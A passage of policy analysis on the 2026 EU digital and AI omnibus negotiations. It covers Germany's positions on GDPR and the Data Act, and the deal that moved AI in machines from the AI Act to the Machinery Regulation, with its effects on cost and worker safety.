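The data omnibus moved more slowly than the AI omnibus, and the Council did not agree its position until 21 October 2026. Germany's most important request on data protection was for the GDPR's definition of personal data to adopt "relative anonymity", an idea from a judgment of the EU's Court of Justice. Under this approach, the same information can be personal data for one organisation and not for another.

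Suppose a hospital replaces patients' names with codes and sends the records to a software company, but keeps the list that links codes to names. The records remain personal data for the hospital, but not for the company if it has no realistic way to identify the patients. The company can then use them to train an AI model without applying the GDPR. This makes medical research and AI development easier, but patients cannot use the GDPR to ask the company what it holds about them.

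The Commission included the idea in its proposal. Germany welcomed this, but in its comments of 30 January, included in the Council of the EU's *Comments from MS on Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), it took seriously the concern that parts of the wording did not properly reflect the court's rulings. By June it was willing to leave the definition unchanged and put the rule in a separate article on coded data. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital rules)* (2026) shows that Czechia called that article a red line. Czechia wanted a legally binding procedure for deciding when coded data fall outside the GDPR, and feared that companies could set up artificial chains of firms to exploit the rule.

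According to heise online, the October paper asked only vaguely for broad exemptions for small companies and low-risk processing. In January Germany went further, seeking to exempt small and medium-sized companies, low-risk processing and certain non-commercial activities from the GDPR entirely, as far as EU primary law and international law allow. The Commission proposed a much smaller change. A tradesperson or sports club, for instance, would no longer have to tell customers or members things they can be expected to know already, but the rest of the GDPR would still apply.

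Germany again said that the level of protection should stay the same. This is hard to reconcile with an exemption based on company size, because a health app with five employees can hold very sensitive data about many people. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also guarantees everyone protection of their personal data, which limits how far such an exemption could go. An exemption for low-risk processing would be more consistent with Germany's commitment to keep the level of protection unchanged.

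Germany's position on AI training became firmer during the negotiations. The Commission had proposed a new Article 88c, which would let companies use personal data to develop and operate AI on the basis of their "legitimate interest". They would not need consent, but would have to weigh their interest against people's rights and let them object. In January Germany said the AI provisions needed more discussion. In June, when the article was no longer in the Council's draft, Germany urged the Council to restore it without its last clause. Czechia called the article essential and reported that universities and industry saw it as a practical measure.

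### Cookies, connected products and incident reports

Websites generally need consent before they store cookies on a visitor's device or read information from it. Germany's October paper proposed dropping this requirement where the storage or access clearly does not affect privacy. heise online doubted that this would often be clear. The proposal would work for a cookie that remembers the chosen language, but companies and regulators could disagree about one that counts visitors.

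By June Germany was demanding an impact assessment of the cookie rules, covering consumers, the digital economy and the media. A large majority of member states had also demanded one. The rules affect the media because many publishers depend on advertising that uses cookies. By contrast, the EU adopted the AI omnibus without a full impact assessment.

The Data Act gives users of connected products, such as cars and industrial machines, a right to the data these products generate. In October Germany proposed narrowing the act's scope and duties and deleting whole parts of it. Germany also wanted to repeal an older regulation on the free movement of non-personal data, and the Commission's proposal included this repeal.

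In June Germany acknowledged that a new draft had taken up its proposals on trade secrets, which allow manufacturers to refuse to share data in some cases. Czechia objected that the draft made these exceptions so broad that it undermined the main principles of the Data Act. Czechia, the Netherlands, Belgium, Malta and Greece preferred the previous version. Germany also asked for better access to data for training and testing AI systems. These aims conflict, because a machine manufacturer benefits from a stronger right to refuse, while a start-up that wants to predict breakdowns from the machine's data needs the manufacturer to share it.

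Germany also opposed the plans for reporting cybersecurity incidents through a single contact point. It wrote that a national version of the proposed European contact point was "not acceptable" and asked for more flexibility. Czechia, by contrast, found the revised text flexible enough.

The three digital rights groups that wrote to the Commission in November 2025 criticised its planned package as a whole. Their letter predates Germany's more detailed comments and the Council's drafts, so it does not address either. But their main complaint, that the changes went beyond simplification, applies more strongly to Germany's wish to exempt small companies from the GDPR than to the Commission's own text.

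Germany made the opposite complaint on 15 June 2026, telling the other governments that it still could not accept the draft because it did not simplify enough. According to the Council of the EU's record, Germany added that Merz might raise the lack of ambition at that week's meeting of EU leaders.

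## The campaign to free industrial AI from the AI Act

Machines with high-risk AI would fall under both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation, the EU's product safety law for machines. German manufacturers complained about this overlap, which a later start date could not resolve. In April 2026 Merz took up their complaint, and Germany expanded its demand from more time to an exemption for industrial AI.

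### Two laws for one forklift

The Machinery Regulation applies, for example, to a forklift with an AI system that recognises people in its path and triggers the emergency brake. The manufacturer must assess the hazards of the whole vehicle, meet health and safety requirements, compile technical documentation and write instructions. The manufacturer then carries out a conformity assessment and attaches the CE mark, which declares that the forklift complies with EU law.

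The regulation also has some rules for AI. If a safety function uses machine learning and has "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", an outside body must assess it. The machine must also be able to record data on the system's safety-related decisions, and authorities can request this data.

If the braking system falls under this rule, it would also have been high-risk under the original AI Act, as a safety component that needs an outside assessment. The manufacturer would then have had two sets of duties:

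| Subject | Machinery Regulation | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | Hazards of the whole forklift, including collisions | Risks of the AI system to health, safety and fundamental rights |
| Training data | No specific requirements | Data quality and checks for bias |
| Records | Data on safety-related decisions of self-evolving systems | Automatic logs throughout the system's lifetime |
| Security | Protection of the controls against tampering | Protection against attacks on the AI, such as manipulated training data |
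| Documentation | Technical file for the forklift | Technical file for the AI system |
| After sale | Corrective action if the machine is unsafe | Planned monitoring and reports of serious incidents |

The two laws overlap most in risk assessment, documentation and record-keeping. The AI Act also adds requirements for training data. If the training images for a forklift's automatic brake show few people in wheelchairs, the brake may react to them too late, and a mechanical check would not reveal the fault.

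The 2026 amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, does not settle how much the AI Act overlaps with product law. Its preamble says that the AI Act complements product law "without duplicating" it, but later says that the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation "might lead to overlaps".

The original AI Act already allowed manufacturers to add the AI documentation to the machine's technical file, extend their existing risk and quality management, and cover the AI and machinery requirements in one conformity assessment. The German electrical and digital industry association ZVEI nevertheless claims in *Industrielle KI im KI-Omnibus* that manufacturers must carry out two separate assessments for one product. This overstates the legal duty, and the same document later acknowledges the combined procedure.

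ZVEI's practical argument is more convincing, but it supports delaying the rules until enough assessment bodies and standards exist, rather than moving machines permanently to another law. Many assessment bodies did not yet have approval under the AI Act, so manufacturers often could not use the combined procedure. Without harmonised standards, many manufacturers could not assess their own products either. The case for a permanent change depends on the overlap in content between the two laws, which would remain after these shortages ended.

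### What the overlap costs

ZVEI cites a European Commission estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 in additional costs for a high-risk AI product. According to ZVEI, this range applies when a manufacturer can reuse existing systems, such as its risk management. If so, the estimate covers the extra cost of complying with the AI Act, including requirements that machinery law lacks. It does not show how much a manufacturer spends on duplicated work.

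ZVEI also cites a Commission figure of up to €319,000 for a single high-risk product. The *Omnibus joint industry letter* (2026) from DIGITALEUROPE, a European association of digital companies, describes the same figure as the initial cost for a small or medium-sized company developing a high-risk system, followed by up to €150,000 a year. According to a footnote in the letter, the €319,000 figure comes from the Commission's original impact assessment.

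Such estimates depend heavily on what a company already has in place. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) reports that Ben Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation included the cost of a quality management system, which can reach hundreds of thousands of euros, in his estimate for the proposed AI Act. Commission staff called that "misleading", arguing that most companies making AI systems already had quality management. The lower range is therefore probably the better guide for an established machine builder, although ZVEI expects the actual costs to exceed it.

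ZVEI puts the total cost of the existing system at €30 billion over five years but does not explain the calculation. At €40,400 per product, that sum would cover more than 740,000 high-risk products.

Its point about small production runs is stronger. Industrial AI systems usually sell in much smaller numbers than consumer products, so the cost is spread over fewer units. An extra €40,400 adds about €800 to the price of each forklift if the manufacturer sells 50, but about €8 if it sells 5,000.

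### From more time to an exemption

IAPP's *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms* notes that Parliament and the Council had already agreed on the new start dates by April 2026. This largely settled Germany's main request of October 2025. The main open question for industry was whether the AI Act should apply directly to AI in products that already had their own safety laws.

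On 19 April 2026, Merz opened the Hannover Messe, a large industrial trade fair, and promised to push for lighter AI rules in the EU. He wanted, where possible, "to exempt industrial AI from the current regulatory straightjacket", Rinke and Burger report in *Germany's Merz says industrial AI needs less stringent EU regulation*. He said industrial AI needed more freedom than consumer AI in order to raise productivity. According to heise online's *Chancellor Merz*, he also argued that Brussels had planned the rules many years earlier without anticipating how widely companies would use AI.

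Merz went further than Wildberger's June 2025 argument about missing standards. He argued that the AI Act would still be the wrong law for industrial AI once the standards were ready.

Merz's distinction between industrial and consumer AI does not match the way the Act measures risk. A forklift with a faulty brake can kill someone, while many consumer applications pose little danger. Merz also emphasised efficiency and lower costs, but AI that only makes production more efficient is generally not a safety component and so would not be high-risk under Annex I. But the old definition of a safety component was unclear, so a cautious manufacturer might have applied the high-risk rules anyway.

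Siemens chief executive Roland Busch said in an interview at the fair that most of the €1 billion the company was investing in industrial AI would go to the United States because of Europe's regulatory burden. The Star's *Siemens warns EU over restrictive rules* (2026) reports that Siemens would give priority to the United States and China if the EU did not change its rules.

The warning shows that a major German company considered the rules a reason to invest elsewhere, but not how much the AI Act contributed to that decision. Busch also criticised the Data Act, which a machinery exemption would not change. The AI Act covers systems sold in the EU wherever they are developed, so moving development abroad would not avoid it.

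The machine builders' association VDMA welcomed Merz's call as coming "at exactly the right time". Its deputy executive director, Hartmut Rauen, called the AI omnibus the last chance to avert double regulation. He argued that the EU could simplify the rules without creating loopholes because it already regulated machine safety strictly, including the use of AI. ZVEI likewise said it wanted a single assessment with the same level of protection.

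Merz joined an existing campaign. The policy brief *Simplifying European AI Regulation* had recommended a more sector-specific approach in October 2025, and ZVEI counted 48 industry associations that supported the idea. The European Parliament had adopted it before Merz spoke.

### How Parliament and the Council reached a deal

The European Commission's AI omnibus did not exempt machines, so the *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) did not assess the effects of moving them to another regime.

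In March 2026 Parliament proposed to delete Section A of Annex I and move all the product laws it lists, including those on machines, medical devices, toys and lifts, to Section B. Each product law would then contain the AI requirements in place of the AI Act.

The governments objected. The Council of the EU's *Revised mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a note dated 17 April, records "no support in the Council" for such a far-reaching change. It warns that the change would largely exempt these products from the high-risk rules for the foreseeable future and lead to different rules in different sectors.

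ZVEI replied that the requirements would remain and only the law containing them would change. But the new requirements would first have to be written, and without a deadline the products could go without them for years. ZVEI answered that the Commission could add them through delegated acts, which are quicker to adopt than new legislation.

Cyprus, negotiating for the Council, offered Parliament a compromise. It would narrow the definition of a safety component, let the Commission limit AI Act requirements where product law already contained similar ones, and provide guidelines on combining procedures. In a note, Cyprus also asked governments which further concessions they could accept if Parliament wanted more. The most far-reaching option was to move some product laws to Section B, "for example the Machinery Regulation".

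The Council was already considering a separate solution for machines two days before Merz's speech, so the idea did not begin with him, though his speech may have helped it gain support.

The 28 April trilogue broke down at around two in the morning over Parliament's plan to move the product laws, according to IAPP. The EU AI Act Newsletter's *Trilogue Breakdown* describes the plan as a push by Parliament's centre-right with German backing. The failure also endangered the delay, because the original high-risk rules were due to start in August and the negotiators had not set a date for new talks.

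Table.Media's *AI Omnibus* (2026) reports that Parliament and the Council reached agreement on 7 May after another night of talks about industrial AI. Parliament dropped its demand to transfer most product laws, and the Council accepted the transfer for machines. The result closely follows the most far-reaching option in the April note.

German industry reacted with relief, according to Hannover Messe's *EU Relaxes Key AI Requirements for the Mechanical Engineering Industry*. The BDI said the deal addressed a key issue for industrial AI. KAN, the German commission for occupational safety and standardisation, noted that the machinery amendment came at short notice and had long been contentious.

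### What changes for machines

The amending law moves the Machinery Regulation to Section B. As a result, the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems no longer apply directly to AI systems in machines, but these systems can still be high-risk under Article 6 of the Act. Table.Media's report that AI systems under the regulation would no longer automatically count as high-risk is therefore not quite accurate.

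The European Commission must instead add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, detailed rules that take effect only if neither Parliament nor the Council objects. Under Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, these must apply by 2 August 2028, the same day as the high-risk rules for other Annex I products. They must reflect the AI Act's requirements on:

- risk management, data, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and security
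- quality management and the storage of logs
- monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents

The protection must be consistent with that of the AI Act. The forklift's manufacturer should therefore still have to check its training data, but under the Machinery Regulation. The change will save work only if the Commission merges overlapping duties instead of copying the AI Act's requirements into the regulation.

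Until AI standards for machines exist, manufacturers can use those written for the AI Act. The lawyers Ahmadi and Haas (2026) advise them not to wait for either set of standards. Manufacturers must still assess risks using current technical standards, and should consider the latest science and technology to avoid liability.

The law also narrows the definition of a safety component for all products. AI used solely for convenience, efficiency or quality control unrelated to safety no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The forklift's braking system remains a safety component because its purpose is to prevent injuries, but a system that plans routes to save battery power normally would not be one.

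The exemption does not cover every use of AI in a factory. Software that evaluates the performance of forklift drivers is high-risk under Annex III because it is used in employment, so the AI Act will apply to it directly from December 2027.

### The products that stayed

Eleven other product laws remain in Section A. They cover medical devices, in vitro diagnostics, radio equipment, toys, lifts, recreational boats, pressure equipment, cableways, protective equipment, gas appliances and equipment for explosive atmospheres.

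The digital industry association Bitkom (2026) called the deal a good signal for industrial AI because it avoided duplicate testing and documentation for machines. But it wanted the same solution for medical devices and radio equipment, which the EU also regulates heavily. DIGITALEUROPE was disappointed that the deal did not extend this solution to them. It said 95 per cent of Europe's medical technology companies were small or medium-sized and would still face overlapping obligations, according to IAPP's *EU AI Act amendment report, EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules*.

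Besides the paperwork, ZVEI argues for including medical devices on the ground that the AI Act aims to minimise risks, while medical device law weighs them against benefits. Scan software that finds more tumours but also raises more false alarms might therefore be judged differently under the two laws. ZVEI also notes that the Commission has proposed moving medical devices to Section B. But such software can seriously harm patients, and moving it would create the same dependence on rules yet to be written.

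Manufacturers of these products can still expect some relief. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify which AI Act requirements it will limit because product law already offers equivalent or better protection. It must also publish, by 1 August 2027, guidelines on avoiding duplicate work, and ask the standards organisations for standards that serve both laws.

The European consumer organisation BEUC sees the Commission's power to limit requirements as a back door for further deregulation (Glismann and Köver, 2026, *EU-Parlament und Rat einigen sich auf gelockerte Pflichten für die Industrie*). As safeguards, the law bars the Commission from lowering the overall level of protection and allows Parliament or the Council to block its decision. Much will depend on how strictly the Commission judges whether the protection is equivalent.

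### The dispute over worker protection

According to DIGITALEUROPE's *Q&A* (2026), critics of Parliament's broader plan included the certification industry, civil society groups, trade unions and parts of the Commission. DIGITALEUROPE accused them of spreading inaccuracies. Both sides had interests at stake, since manufacturers pay for the assessments that certification companies sell.

After the law took effect, Ståhl and Romani (2026) set out the European Trade Union Confederation's objections in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*. They describe a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a worker stepping out from behind boxes. The emergency brake does not engage, and the driver stops just in time. No record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system caused the failure.

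Ståhl and Romani warn that machines will lack AI-specific safeguards until the Commission acts, possibly not before August 2028. They add that technical standards cannot fill the gap, because a standard explains how to meet a legal requirement but cannot create one.

Even if machines had stayed in Section A, the general delay would have postponed the AI Act's requirements for them until August 2028, so the move to Section B did not create this waiting period by itself. Existing machine safety law continues to apply in the meantime, as VDMA's argument implies. The Machinery Regulation also has its own rules on recording the decisions of self-evolving safety systems, so the claim that it contains no equivalent AI-specific obligations goes too far. But it has no comparable requirements for training data, which could have caused the failure in the example.

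The greater risk is that the Commission finishes late. The AI Act's rules for medical devices start automatically in August 2028, but those for machines depend on the delegated acts. The Commission already missed its February 2026 deadline for guidelines on high-risk systems. Ståhl and Romani therefore ask for a clear timetable with milestones, and for the rules well before the deadline.

The transfer to the Machinery Regulation may also remove some protections. Article 26 of the AI Act requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, but it is not among the provisions that the Commission must carry over. General workplace safety law would still bind employers, but workers would lose the AI Act's specific right to know about the system.
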